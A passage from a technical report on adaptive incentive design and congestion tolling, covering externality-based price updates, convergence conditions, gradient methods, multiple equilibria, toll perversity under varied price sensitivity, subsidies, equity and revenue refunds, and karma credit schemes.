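x_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k)x_k + γ_k f(x_k, p_k)

p_{k+1} = (1 − β_k)p_k + β_k e(x_k)

In round k, the agents' actions are x_k and the prices are p_k. The agents move a fraction γ_k of the way towards a response f, such as each agent's best reply to the others' latest actions. Each price moves a smaller fraction β_k of the way towards e(x_k), the externality at the current actions. The designer doesn't need to know f.

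When an agent's action is a quantity, its externality is ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i, where Φ is the social cost and ℓ_i is the agent's own cost before payments. To compute this, the designer must generally observe each agent's marginal cost at its current action, which is hard when preferences are hidden.

Some problems require much less information. On a road, the externality is the traffic multiplied by the slope of the delay function, so it can be calculated from traffic counts and a delay formula. In electricity, the social cost is often the grid's cost plus the households' private costs, and the private costs cancel when the price is calculated. If the grid's cost is a tenth of the square of total use and households use 20 units in total, one more unit adds about 4 to the cost. Every household then pays 4 per unit, regardless of how much it values heating.

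The updates can come to rest only at the social optimum. At rest, each agent's price equals its externality, so its marginal cost plus its price equals the marginal social cost. The agents are also at a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can lower its own cost, including the price, by a small change. No small change can then lower the social cost either, and if the social cost is strictly convex, this is true only at its minimum. The resting prices are unique because the optimum determines the externalities, which determine the prices. The argument requires that every set of prices has a single Nash equilibrium and that this equilibrium moves continuously as prices change.

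### Step sizes on the two roads

In the example from the start of the report, the first road takes 1 hour and the second takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it. If drivers settle fully after each toll change, the second road's total cost x + p equals 1, so x = 1 − p. The externality on the second road is x, so the toll moves from p to p + β(x − p) = p + β(1 − 2p). Each change multiplies the toll's difference from 0.5 by 1 − 2β, so the difference can shrink or grow depending on β.

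| Toll changes so far | Toll, step 0.25 | Share on second road | Average hours | Toll, step 1 | Share on second road | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.813 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.766 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.754 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a step of 0.25, each update halves the gap between the toll and 0.5. With a step of 1, the authority charges the full externality of the last traffic it saw. The toll then swings between 0 and 1 forever, and average travel time is no better than without a toll.

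Suppose instead that drivers close only a tenth of the gap to their new equilibrium each day, while the authority still changes the toll daily with a step of 0.25. The second road is still crowded when the authority counts, so the toll climbs past its target of 0.5 and reaches 0.75 after a week. It comes back to within 0.06 of the target on day 16.

If the authority waits 30 days between changes, drivers close about 96 percent of the gap each time and the toll follows the table closely. But the toll then takes 60 days to come equally close. Changing the toll less often avoids overcharging drivers but delays the benefits. Frequent price changes may also discourage people from taking part, according to Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*.

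### Conditions for convergence

The general results require both steps to shrink over time. Each sequence of steps must add up to infinity, so that prices can move as far as necessary, while the squares of the steps add up to a finite number. The ratio of the price's step to the agents' step, β_k/γ_k, must also go to zero. For example, γ_k = k^(−0.6) and β_k = k^(−0.9) satisfy these conditions. The price's step is about a quarter of the agents' step in round 100 and about a sixteenth in round 10,000. Mathematicians call this a two-timescale process, and it lets them study the prices as if the agents had already settled.

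Maheshwari and colleagues also need the agents' adjustments to lead to the equilibrium from any starting point when prices are held fixed, and the prices to settle when they follow dp/dt = e(x*(p)) − p, where x*(p) is the equilibrium at prices p. Convergence is global if the prices settle from any starting values and both prices and actions stay bounded. It is local if the prices settle only when they start near their limit.

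They prove global convergence for a class of aggregative games, in which each agent's cost depends on its own action and a weighted sum of the other agents' actions. The social cost is the squared distance from a target. The main condition is that the matrix of influences is symmetric and positive definite. For two agents with costs x₁²/2 + cx₁x₂ and x₂²/2 + cx₁x₂, this requires c to lie strictly between −1 and 1, so that each agent's marginal cost depends more on its own action than on the other agent's.

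For road networks they prove only local convergence. Tolls must start near their optimal values and traffic near its equilibrium, and the steps must be small. Delay functions must be convex and strictly increasing, and at the optimal tolls, every route that ties for the lowest total of delay and toll must carry some traffic. The first road in the example falls outside these conditions because its delay is constant, but the calculation above shows that its toll still converges.

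Shrinking steps are more useful in a proof than in setting real tolls. By round 10,000 in the example above, the toll moves only 0.025 percent of the way towards the externality each round, so it would hardly react to a new bridge. An authority that expects traffic to change would have to keep its steps from shrinking and accept that the toll never quite stops moving.

### Following the gradient of social cost

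Many earlier methods adjust prices using the gradient, the rate at which the social cost at equilibrium changes with each price. In the two-road example, that cost is 1 − p + p², and its derivative is 2p − 1. A step of size β against the derivative changes the toll from p to p + β(1 − 2p), the same update as the externality rule. But the authority has to know how drivers respond to the toll to compute the derivative, while the externality rule requires only a count and a delay function.

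Computing the agents' response is also slow, because the standard approach solves for the equilibrium before every price change. In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) avoid this by having the designer and the agents take turns, one step each. The designer estimates the gradient from the agents' current actions, as if these were the equilibrium. The estimate is biased at first, but the bias disappears as the agents approach equilibrium.

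In a simulated emission tax on 100 firms, their method took 2.09 seconds, compared with 11.29 and 71.56 seconds for two methods that solved for the equilibrium each time. If agents' actions are unconstrained, their bound on the squared error in prices after k rounds falls as k^(−2/3), so halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. If agents divide themselves among a fixed set of options, as drivers do among routes, the bound falls as k^(−2/7), and halving it takes about 11 times as many rounds.

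These guarantees assume that the social cost at equilibrium is a strongly convex function of the prices, shaped like a bowl with no flat parts. Maheshwari and colleagues give a counterexample in which two links connect the same two places, and the hours each link takes equal the share of drivers on it. While the tolls p₁ and p₂ differ by at most 1, the first link's share is (1 + p₂ − p₁)/2 and the social cost is ((p₁ − p₂)² + 1)/2. When they differ by more than 1, everyone takes the link with the lower toll and the social cost stays at 1.

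If the tolls are 2 on the first link and 0 on the second, a small change in either does not affect traffic. The gradient is zero, so the method stops there, with a social cost of 1 when the lowest possible is 0.5. The externality rule lowers the toll on the first link, which is empty, and raises the toll on the second. With a step of 0.25, the tolls become 1.5 and 0.25, then 1.125 and 0.44. Drivers then start to return to the first link, and both tolls approach 0.5.

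Maheshwari and colleagues correctly add that almost all the points where the gradient method can stop are inefficient, but this doesn't show how often the method reaches them. If the starting tolls differ by less than 1, small gradient steps lead to equal tolls, which are optimal here. A cap on tolls would therefore remove the problem in this example. The convexity assumption would still fail, because raising both tolls equally leaves the social cost unchanged.

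Gradient methods also have an advantage when the authority can toll only some roads. Suppose it can toll only the first of these two links. The externality rule then settles at a toll of 1/3, which moves a third of the first link's traffic to the second and raises the social cost from 0.5 to 0.556. This happens because the rule charges for delay on the first link but not for the equal problem on the second. The gradient method lowers the toll to zero. Liu and colleagues tested their gradient method on the Sioux Falls road network with tolls on only 20 links. It converged faster and more steadily with the step sizes from their theory than with the alternatives they tried.

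### Prices without a model of the response

The derivative of the social cost with respect to prices combines two things: how the social cost changes with the agents' actions, and how the actions change with prices. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, drop the second part. Their social-gradient method raises the price of an action whenever more of that action would raise the social cost, in proportion to the size of the effect:

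p_{k+1} = p_k + β_k ∇Φ(x_k)

Take the agent from the section on learning preferences, which chooses u = b + ca when the designer offers a payment of a per unit. The designer wants u = 2, so let the social cost be (u − 2)²/2. The rule raises the payment by β(2 − u) in each round. With b = 0.5, c = 1 and β = 0.5, the payment runs 0, 0.75, 1.125, 1.3125 and the action runs 0.5, 1.25, 1.625, 1.8125. The action approaches the target without the designer estimating b or c. Engineers call this integral control and use it, for instance, to keep turning up the heat while a room is too cold. The designer still needs some idea of how strongly the agent reacts, because if c were 5, each step would overshoot by more than the last.

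With many agents, the method works if the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that each agent's own action affects its marginal cost more than the other agents' actions do. Raising a set of prices then moves the actions, taken together, in the opposite direction. A small enough step therefore lowers the social cost, though the designer can't tell by how much. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that prices and actions converge to the social optimum under any learning rule that reliably approaches the equilibrium, if prices change on a slower timescale than actions. The result also requires the social cost to be strongly convex, with its minimum inside the agents' limits.

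This method and the externality rule give the same price update when an agent has settled and is not at a limit. In that case, the agent's marginal cost plus its price is zero, so the externality minus the current price equals the marginal social cost. The newer proof doesn't require agents to influence each other symmetrically, and one of the accompanying simulations uses a network in which two agents can affect each other differently.

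The two rules require the designer to know different things. If the social cost is a distance from a target, the designer can compute the social gradient from the actions alone, but needs the agents' private marginal costs to compute the externality. If the social cost includes the agents' private costs, as in the electricity example, the designer needs those marginal costs for the social gradient but not for the externality.

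The proof requires the designer to know in advance a safe set of prices that contains the optimal ones, and to skip any update that would move prices outside this set. But the set's boundary depends on how agents respond, which the designer doesn't know. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest a conservative guess and leave a better solution to future work.

Their simulations cover a five-player game and a two-player game, with the target known in both. In the five-player game, prices converged from all 100 random starting points. The two-player simulations varied how much slower the prices moved than the players. Too small a difference in speed biased the prices because the players had not settled, and too large a difference slowed the prices down, as with the daily and monthly tolls above.

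### Several possible responses

All the guarantees so far assume a single equilibrium for each set of prices. In the game of two neighbours and an old habit, each neighbour receives 1 if both keep the habit, more if both give it up, and nothing if they differ. If the designer pays s to anyone who gives it up, a neighbour who switches alone receives only s, so neither switches until s exceeds 1. A small subsidy therefore produces no response, and a gradient method stops at a subsidy of zero.

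If the equilibria are isolated, the method of Liu and colleagues moves toward the one that the agents' own adjustments lead to, which may be the wrong one, as with the neighbours. If the equilibria form a continuous range, Liu and colleagues assume that agents choose with some randomness, which makes the predicted outcome unique. This assumption is plausible for drivers, who don't compare travel times to the second.

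A single agent may also have several equally good plans. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies agents that plan ahead, such as robots that each choose a route through a grid to collect rewards. The agents don't affect each other, but the designer's payoff depends on their combined actions. The designer offers them extra rewards for certain actions in certain places.

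Wei and colleagues turn this two-level problem into a single one. Their algorithm chooses the payments and the agents' plans together, requiring each plan to be as good for the agent as its best response. When an agent has several best plans, the algorithm picks the one the designer prefers. The result is therefore optimistic, although in simple cases a slightly larger payment would break the tie.

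The algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change in payments or plans brings an improvement. Wei and colleagues use an example to show that such a point can be far from optimal. One agent changes its plan for a payment of 1 and the other for a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if only one changes its plan and 6 if both do. Its best choice is to pay only the first agent, for a net gain of 4. But paying nothing is also a stationary point, because a small payment, such as 0.1, costs money and changes nobody's plan.

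In a test with two robots on a six-by-six grid, the designer wanted the robots to end at goals they valued less. Wei and colleagues ran the algorithm three times with the same initial payments but different initial plans. The designer's final payoff was 0.07 starting from the robots' own best plans, 1.75 from a mixed start and 8.94 from the plans the designer liked best. A designer should therefore try several starting points and keep the best result. These trials can be run on a computer only because the method assumes that the designer knows each agent's rewards and how each agent moves.

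Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, deal with multiple equilibria by using correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which generally isn't true of Nash equilibria. They can therefore select the most random correlated equilibrium, which is unique and changes smoothly enough with the payoffs for gradient methods to work.

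A pretrained neural network estimates this equilibrium for any two-player game with 2 to 16 actions per player. Thoma and colleagues call it a differentiable equilibrium block because they can also compute how its estimate changes with the payoffs. They use it to train a second network that proposes incentives for a whole family of problems, so a new problem doesn't require a new search.

Thoma and colleagues tested it on contracts for two agents whose actions the designer can't see, and on taxes that spread jobs across machines. According to the equilibrium network, the contracts raised the designer's average payoff by 0.25 and did at least as well as offering no contract in 79 percent of cases. When they computed the equilibria with a conventional solver instead, the gain fell to 0.05 and the share to 52 percent. The taxes reduced the time the busiest machine needs by 0.339 according to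 the network, but by only 0.096 according to the solver. Under a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium, in which agents decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear its recommendation, the gain from contracts was 0.33 according to the network and 0.20 according to the solver.

The second network had probably learned to exploit errors in the equilibrium network. Thoma and colleagues suggest retraining the equilibrium network on the games that the second one produces. Until that works, a designer should check each proposed incentive with an exact solver, which is feasible for games of this size. Agents may not play the most random equilibrium even if it is calculated correctly. A mediator could recommend it, but road users without one may settle on another.

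### Delay functions and money

Road tolls based on the externality depend on the delay function, but moderate errors in estimating that function do limited harm in the two-road example. If the authority believes the second road's delay rises half as fast as it does, the toll settles at 1/3 instead of 1/2. If it believes the delay rises twice as fast, the toll settles at 2/3. In both cases the average travel time is 0.778 hours, which keeps 89 percent of the possible saving.

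Errors matter more when delay rises steeply. If congestion delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, the externality is four times the delay each driver suffers from congestion. An authority that assumed delay grows with the square of traffic would measure the same delay but charge half the right toll. It could estimate the curve from its traffic counts and travel times, much as a designer estimates unknown preferences, but Maheshwari and colleagues leave open how to do this while prices are also changing. The authority also has to convert hours into money, which is simple only if all drivers value their time equally.

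The methods also differ in whether they account for the designer's spending. Maheshwari and colleagues leave social costs that depend on the payments to future work. *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Kung, 2011), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, considers a designer with a limited budget who wants an agent to choose one action as often as possible. The designer sees only the agent's choices and doesn't know how it learns. If the budget is a fixed amount per round, the designer does best by offering all of it for the target action every round. If one budget covers all rounds, no method does well in every case, because the designer can't tell whether it is better to spend now or after the agent has gained experience.

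### Agents who do not settle, or who look ahead

The externality rule works with any learning rule that leads to equilibrium, but some learning rules don't lead there. Maheshwari and colleagues note that best replies converge in some important classes of games but not in others. Changing the tolls more slowly would not help in the traffic that Chotibut and colleagues describe. When one route's share of the traffic alternates between 14 and 86 percent, a slowly changing toll follows the average externality. If delays are proportional to traffic, this average equals the externality at equilibrium, so the tolls would settle near the right values while travel time stayed 50 percent too high.

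Traffic eventually settles if drivers react less strongly as they gain experience, but Chotibut and colleagues prove that with enough drivers this can take arbitrarily long. If the number of drivers keeps growing, traffic may never settle. An authority should therefore check how much traffic varies from day to day before it relies on an average. If traffic swings, the authority can try to get fewer drivers to reconsider their routes at the same time, which would reduce the swings without forcing an uneven split.

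Agents may also fail to settle because their circumstances keep changing. In problems like the pollution example of Zhang and colleagues, current actions change future costs, so the equilibrium can move even when prices are fixed. A designer who waits for agents to settle may wait too long.

Finally, the proofs assume that agents respond to the current price without trying to influence the next one. A single driver among thousands has no reason to try, but a large electricity user does. Suppose the social-gradient rule has brought the agent above to u = 2 at a payment of 1.5 per unit, and the agent then drops to 1.9 and stays there. The agent loses only 0.005 in the first round, and the designer raises the payment by 0.05 every round in response to the shortfall of 0.1. After 100 rounds the agent receives 6.5 per unit, although u is still 0.1 below what the designer wanted.

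Smaller steps slow the rise in the payment. If the designer's step in round k is 1/k, the payment rises by only about 1 in the first 10,000 rounds, and it eventually stops at the edge of the safe set. The externality rule would keep the payment at 1.5, because the agent's marginal cost at 1.9 is lower by exactly the shortfall. But the designer has to know the agent's marginal cost to apply that rule, and an agent willing to hold back its effort would be just as willing to misreport its costs.

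## Tolls when people value money differently

A toll of 2 dollars may send one driver to a slower road and leave another driver's route unchanged. The two-road example has so far measured money in hours of travel and assumed that every driver converts one into the other at the same rate. Let s be a driver's price sensitivity, the extra hours of travel the driver would accept to avoid a toll of 1. This is the inverse of what the driver would pay to save an hour, so people with high incomes usually have a low s.

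With a toll of p, the second road costs a driver x + sp, while the first still costs 1. The table compares two kinds of toll when all drivers have the same s but the authority doesn't know its value.

| Price sensitivity s | Share on second road, fixed toll of 0.5 | Average hours | Share on second road, toll equal to its current use | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
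| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.778 |

If s is 2, the fixed toll empties the second road, and drivers are no better off than with no toll. A toll equal to current use falls as drivers leave, which limits the error. Repeatedly adjusting the toll towards an even split would reach 0.75 for any s, but the authority would have to know that an even split is best.

### When a toll does harm

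Neither toll in the table does worse than no toll, but on other roads both can. Suppose the first road takes 1.8 hours instead of 1. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road and spends an hour. The best split puts 90 percent of drivers on the second road, for an average of 0.99 hours, and a fixed toll of 0.9 achieves it if s is 1. If s is 2, the same toll sends everyone to the first road and the average rises to 1.8 hours. A toll equal to current use is also worse than no toll when s is 2, but the average rises only to 1.08 hours.

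In *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, Brown and Marden (2019) ask whether any toll formula can rule out such harm. In their model, the toll on each road may depend only on that road's traffic and delay function. The authority can therefore set a road's toll without knowing the rest of the network, and doesn't have to recalculate every toll when a road closes. Drivers' sensitivities lie between a lower and an upper limit, but the authority doesn't know their distribution. The perversity index of a formula is the total delay with tolls divided by the total delay without them, in the worst case over all networks and populations. An index above 1 means the formula increases total delay for at least one combination of network and population.

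They prove that if the formula has to work on every network, and some drivers may be almost indifferent to tolls, any formula that improves the price of anarchy has an index above 1. This means that a formula that helps in the worst case must do harm on some other network.

The first part of the proof uses small networks on which drivers already choose the best routes, so that a harmless toll must not move anyone. For example, if one route consists of two roads in a row and another consists of a single road with the same total delay, the tolls on the two routes must also be equal. Such tests rule out every formula except

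toll = κ₁ · delay + κ₂ · traffic · slope of the delay function,

where the second term is a multiple of the marginal-cost toll. If κ₂ is zero, the toll raises or lowers the cost of every route in the same proportion, so nobody changes route. A useful formula therefore needs a positive κ₂.

The second part shows that any positive κ₂ does harm on a network based on one that the mathematician Dietrich Braess made famous. The travel time in hours on each of roads A and B equals the units of traffic on it. There are four routes. The first combines A with a road that always takes an hour, the second combines B with a similar road, the third uses A and then B, and the fourth is a bypass that always takes 3 hours. The network carries two units of traffic. Without tolls, one unit takes each of the first two routes, and everyone spends 2 hours, for a total of 4. No other split gives a lower total.

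Now the authority charges marginal-cost tolls, which on A and B equal the traffic. Suppose one unit of drivers ignores tolls and the other has a sensitivity of 1. The drivers who ignore tolls can use A and then B, which still takes them 2 hours. Both roads are then as busy as before, although they carry only half the drivers. For the others, either of the first two routes now costs 3: an hour on A or B, a toll of 1 and an hour on the fixed road. The bypass also costs 3, and if they all take it, the total delay rises from 4 to 5.

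With these numbers the sensitive drivers are indifferent, and the original split remains one of the equilibria. Brown and Marden remove the tie by changing the numbers slightly. If the fixed roads take 1.125 hours and the less sensitive drivers have a sensitivity of one eighth, tolls raise the total from 4.5 to 5, and no equilibrium with tolls has a lower total.

Parallel roads, which share no stretch with each other, are an exception. On these, charging a fraction of the marginal-cost toll never does harm if the fraction is at most 1 divided by the highest sensitivity. If sensitivities range from 0.5 to 2, the authority can safely charge half the marginal-cost toll. When the first road takes 1.8 hours, the half toll gives the best split if everyone has a sensitivity of 2, and changes nothing if everyone has a sensitivity of 0.5. In the original example, where the first road takes 1 hour,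 drivers with a sensitivity of 0.5 average 0.84 hours under the half toll and 0.778 hours under the full one, so the half toll loses part of the benefit in this case in order to avoid harm in others.

Brown and Marden find a similar conflict on general networks even when all drivers share one unknown sensitivity. Among formulas of the form above with κ₁ and κ₂ capped, the one with the best price of anarchy has a perversity index equal to its price of anarchy. The networks where it performs worst would do better without tolls.

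### Paying drivers instead of charging them

An authority could also pay drivers to take the first road. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares subsidies with tolls under the same budget limit, which caps the toll or subsidy on each road at β times its delay.

If every driver has a sensitivity of 1, subsidies make better use of a small budget than tolls do. With β = 0.5, the highest toll on the second road is x/2, so two thirds of drivers stay there and the average trip takes 0.778 hours. A subsidy of 0.5 on the first road lowers its cost to 0.5, and drivers split evenly. This works because multiplying all costs by the same number leaves drivers' choices unchanged. A toll of x on the second road makes the roads cost 1 and 2x, and halving both gives 0.5 and x, the costs under the subsidy.

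The difference is larger when congestion builds up steeply. *Carrots or Sticks?* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2019), an earlier version of the comparison, gives an example in which the second road has a delay of x⁴. A subsidy of 0.8 on the first road, which is less than that road's delay, then has the same effect as a marginal-cost toll on the second road of four times its delay.

Subsidies lose this advantage when drivers' sensitivities vary. A subsidy of 0.5 on the first road creates the same price difference as a fixed toll of 0.5 on the second, so it gives the results in the second and third columns of the first table, including the average of 1 hour when s is 2. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if a toll and a subsidy perform equally well when all drivers have the same sensitivity, and each is the best available under its own budget limit, differences in sensitivity never hurt the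 toll more than the subsidy.

For parallel roads with straight-line delay functions, all of them in use before any incentive, they calculate how the best toll and the best subsidy compare. If sensitivities range from 0.5 to 2, the guaranteed price of anarchy is as follows:

| Budget limit β | Best toll | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

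With no budget limit, tolls can almost completely overcome differences between drivers. Suppose the authority charges 10 on the first road and 20x on the second, which is ten times the delay that one more driver adds to the total on each. The tolls then outweigh the delays so much that nearly everyone compares only the tolls. The average trip takes 0.752 hours if everyone has a sensitivity of 0.5, and even closer to 0.75 if everyone has 2. But drivers would pay at least 10 for a trip that takes at most an hour, and a driver with s = 1 regards a toll of 10 as equivalent to ten hours of travel. The model assumes that they would all still travel.

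Subsidies can't achieve this, however large they are, if the authority sets each road's subsidy using only that road's traffic. But an authority that knows the total traffic could pay drivers on the first road an amount equal to the share of drivers on the second, which would have the same effect as a toll of that amount on the second road. Subsidies are therefore weak in this example because of the budget limit and because they are set with local information.

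### Worst cases and known networks

The perversity theorem is less of a concern for an authority that knows the road network. In the Braess example, the authority would see that drivers already take the best routes, and would charge nothing. If it also knows the traffic and the distribution of sensitivities, it can calculate fixed tolls that produce the best traffic pattern on any network. But if any of this information is wrong, fixed tolls are not guaranteed to produce that pattern and can make traffic worse, as when a toll of 0.9 raised the average travel time from 1 hour to 1.8 hours.

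The possible gain from tolls may also be small on real networks. In *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) modelled the San Francisco Bay Area's motorways as a network of 17 locations, using traffic counts, phone location data and census data from 2019. They estimated that low-, middle- and high-income drivers would pay about $10, $30 and $70 to save an hour. The price of anarchy during the morning rush was 1.04, so even perfect tolls would cut total travel time by only about 4 percent. They cite studies that found values close to 1 for London, Boston, New York and Singapore, and proofs that the ratio approaches 1 as traffic grows.

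When tolls can save at most 4 percent, a moderate error can cancel the benefit. The Bay Area charged 7 dollars on each of five bridges, in one direction. In the model, travel times were slightly longer with this flat toll than with no toll, because it did not move traffic from the crowded eastern side of the bay to the western side. This result assumes a fixed number of car trips, so it leaves out any trips that the toll prevents.

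Some worst cases also deserve less weight because agents have little reason to stay in them. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) studies this with a stability margin, which measures how satisfied agents are overall with their choices at an equilibrium, relative to an optimal allocation. In the first version of the Braess example, the drivers on the bypass would lose nothing by returning to their old routes along with the others.

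A designer with a good model of the network should therefore worry more about errors in its estimates of people's sensitivity to tolls than about worst-case networks. It can simulate each proposed toll across the plausible range of sensitivities and reject any toll that does worse than no toll at some point in that range.

### Who bears the cost

Differences between drivers can also make a toll easier to set. Suppose half the drivers have a sensitivity of 0.5 and half have 2. With a fixed toll of 0.5 and drivers split evenly between the roads, the second road costs the less sensitive drivers 0.75, so they stay on it. It would cost the more sensitive drivers 1.5, so they take the first road. This split minimizes average travel time, at 0.75 hours, and any toll between 0.25 and 1 would produce it.

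But only the second group moves. Compared with no toll, the first group's cost falls from 1 to 0.75, while the second group's stays at 1. If the authority returns the revenue as an equal dividend of 0.25, the dividend is worth an eighth of an hour to a driver in the first group and half an hour to one in the second. The first group's cost becomes 0.625 and the second group's 0.5, so the second group, which gave up the faster road, gains more.

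Whether this outcome is fair depends on the measure. Some researchers compare the travel times of people making the same trip. By that measure the dividend changes nothing, since one group still takes twice as long as the other. Maheshwari and colleagues compare the percentage change in each group's total cost since the tolls began. By their measure, the first group fares better by 25 percentage points before the dividend, but the second group fares better by 12.5 points after it.

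In the Bay Area model, the 7-dollar toll is equivalent to 42 minutes of travel for a low-income driver and 6 minutes for a high-income driver. Maheshwari and colleagues compared it with four alternatives, which differ in whether the toll varies by income group and whether it applies to all roads or only selected ones. The table gives the percentage of drivers whose travel time, tolls and fuel together are equivalent to at least 90 minutes.

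| Scheme | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 39 | 28 | 27 |
| 7 dollars per bridge | 51 | 31 | 28 |
| Same tolls for everyone, all roads | 55 | 35 | 30 |
| Same tolls for everyone, selected roads | 43 | 30 | 27 |
| Tolls by income, all roads | 42 | 30 | 27 |
| Tolls by income, selected roads | 42 | 31 | 26 |

Both schemes that toll every road minimise travel time, but the one that charges everyone the same leaves more low-income drivers with high costs than any other scheme. Tolls that vary with income avoid most of this harm, but the authority must know each driver's income, which drivers would gain by understating. Charging everyone the same on selected roads does almost as well for low-income drivers without that information, and improves on the flat bridge toll in both travel time and fairness. Every scheme leaves more low-income drivers with high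 costs than no toll would, so how the revenue is used matters a great deal.

### Returning the revenue

The Inequity Theorem, an earlier result, holds that any tolls on people travelling between the same two places increase inequality. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) proves that refunds can reverse this effect. In the paper's model, everyone pays the same toll on a given road, and people with the same income, value of time and trip get the same refund whichever route they take. The refunds add up to the toll revenue.

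They prove that some combination of tolls and refunds lowers the total cost of travel, leaves every group better off than with no tolls, and does not increase inequality. Among the schemes that make no group worse off, one achieves both the lowest total cost and the lowest inequality. The two aims are compatible because lower travel costs leave more money after every group has been compensated, and the authority can give that money to the poorest. If the authority measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unequally incomes are spread, the best refunds raise the lowest incomes as far as possible.

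Jalota and colleagues describe this as a theoretical limit, because the authority has to know each group's income, value of time and trip. People who could claim to belong to a different group would have a reason to lie. Refunds in the model can also be negative, which taxes some groups. An equal dividend avoids both problems, and an earlier result they cite shows that it can make everyone better off when all drivers travel between the same two places. When drivers' trips differ, it may not compensate someone who has to cross a tolled bridge every day.

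Defining total cost also involves a judgement about fairness. Jalota and colleagues weight each hour by what the traveller would pay to save it. In the two-road example, an hour of the first group's time would count four times as much as an hour of the second group's. Maheshwari and colleagues count all hours equally, partly because unweighted travel time is a better guide to pollution.

These schemes all add fairness to a model in which people care only about their own time and money. Ratliff and colleagues suggest making fairness part of the model itself, for example by letting agents become less loyal to a designer whose incentives they consider unfair. A platform that treated some drivers badly would then lose them, and would have to account for this when setting its payments.

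### Credits in place of money

If the authority doesn't want income to determine who gets the faster road, it can use credits that nobody can buy. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes such a system, in which each user holds tokens, called karma, and bids some of them whenever a scarce resource is available. The highest bidders get the resource, and each gives up tokens equal to the lowest winning bid. The system then redistributes those tokens, so users who go without today can bid more later.

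In the two-road example, the authority could admit half the drivers to the second road each day. Average travel time would be 0.75 hours, as under the best toll, but drivers would take turns. Suppose each driver is in a hurry on half of all days, and an hour's delay matters five times as much on those days as on others. With random admission, the half hour saved by those admitted would be worth an average of 0.75 per driver per day, measured in hours of delay on an unhurried day. If a karma scheme always admitted exactly the drivers in a hurry, the average would be 1.25.

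People don't bid that well. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea online with 400 people in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired participants at random and privately showed each one how urgent their need was. The higher bidder won points equal to their own urgency and gave up the amount they had bid, which the software shared among the group. Participants earned more money for a higher score.

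Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than expected under random allocation. When urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability, the median group gained about 5 percent. When it was usually 1 but 9 in a quarter of cases, the median gain was about 9 percent. Always giving the resource to the person with the more urgent need would have gained about 33 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, so the groups typically achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. The main mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. Participants who could bid only nothing or half their karma did about as well as those who could bid any amount, so a real scheme could be very simple.

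Elokda and colleagues report that 90 percent of participants did better than under random allocation. They ranked participants by result and compared each tenth with the corresponding tenth in simulations of random allocation, so some people in that 90 percent scored less than the expected score under random allocation. The lowest tenth did worse than under random allocation, mainly because it included most of the 23 people who stopped taking part. The software bid zero for them, so they rarely won. A city that used karma for road space would have to decide what to do about residents who never learn to bid.

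Food banks in the United States have used a similar system, in which they bid "shares" for donated food. Elokda and colleagues cite evidence that the system increased participation and helped donations move more freely. But food banks have staff who can bid every day, so this success may not carry over to commuters.

### Loss aversion, reference points and satisficing

People differ from the drivers in a standard model in more than their price sensitivity. *The Design and Analysis of a Mobility Game* (2022) notes that most game theory on transport assumes that every traveller is selfish, risk-neutral and always maximises utility. *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) models several departures from this assumption as biases in the costs that agents perceive. For example, a driver who gives weight w to the delay they impose on others behaves like a selfish driver with a price sensitivity of w who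 faces a marginal-cost toll.

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes a less convenient bias, in which people judge an outcome z against a reference point z₀. They value a gain at (z − z₀)^α and a loss at −k(z₀ − z)^α, where α is at most 1. If k is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion.

This affects the choice between tolls and subsidies. Suppose drivers treat free travel as their reference point, with α = 1 and k = 2. A fixed toll of 0.5 on the second road then feels like 1 and empties that road, while a subsidy of 0.5 on the first road feels like 0.5 and produces the best split. Ferguson and colleagues assume that each driver is equally sensitive to tolls and subsidies. If drivers later get used to the toll, their reference point shifts and the same toll has a weaker effect.

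Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes*, study many agents whose choices follow prospect theory. Each agent divides a budget between a safe option and a shared resource that becomes more likely to fail as total use rises. The designer taxes each unit of use. When crowding lowers the return, as on a road, total use falls steadily as the tax rises. When use raises the return, as in a file-sharing network, a higher tax can increase use, and there may be no tax that achieves the best level of use.

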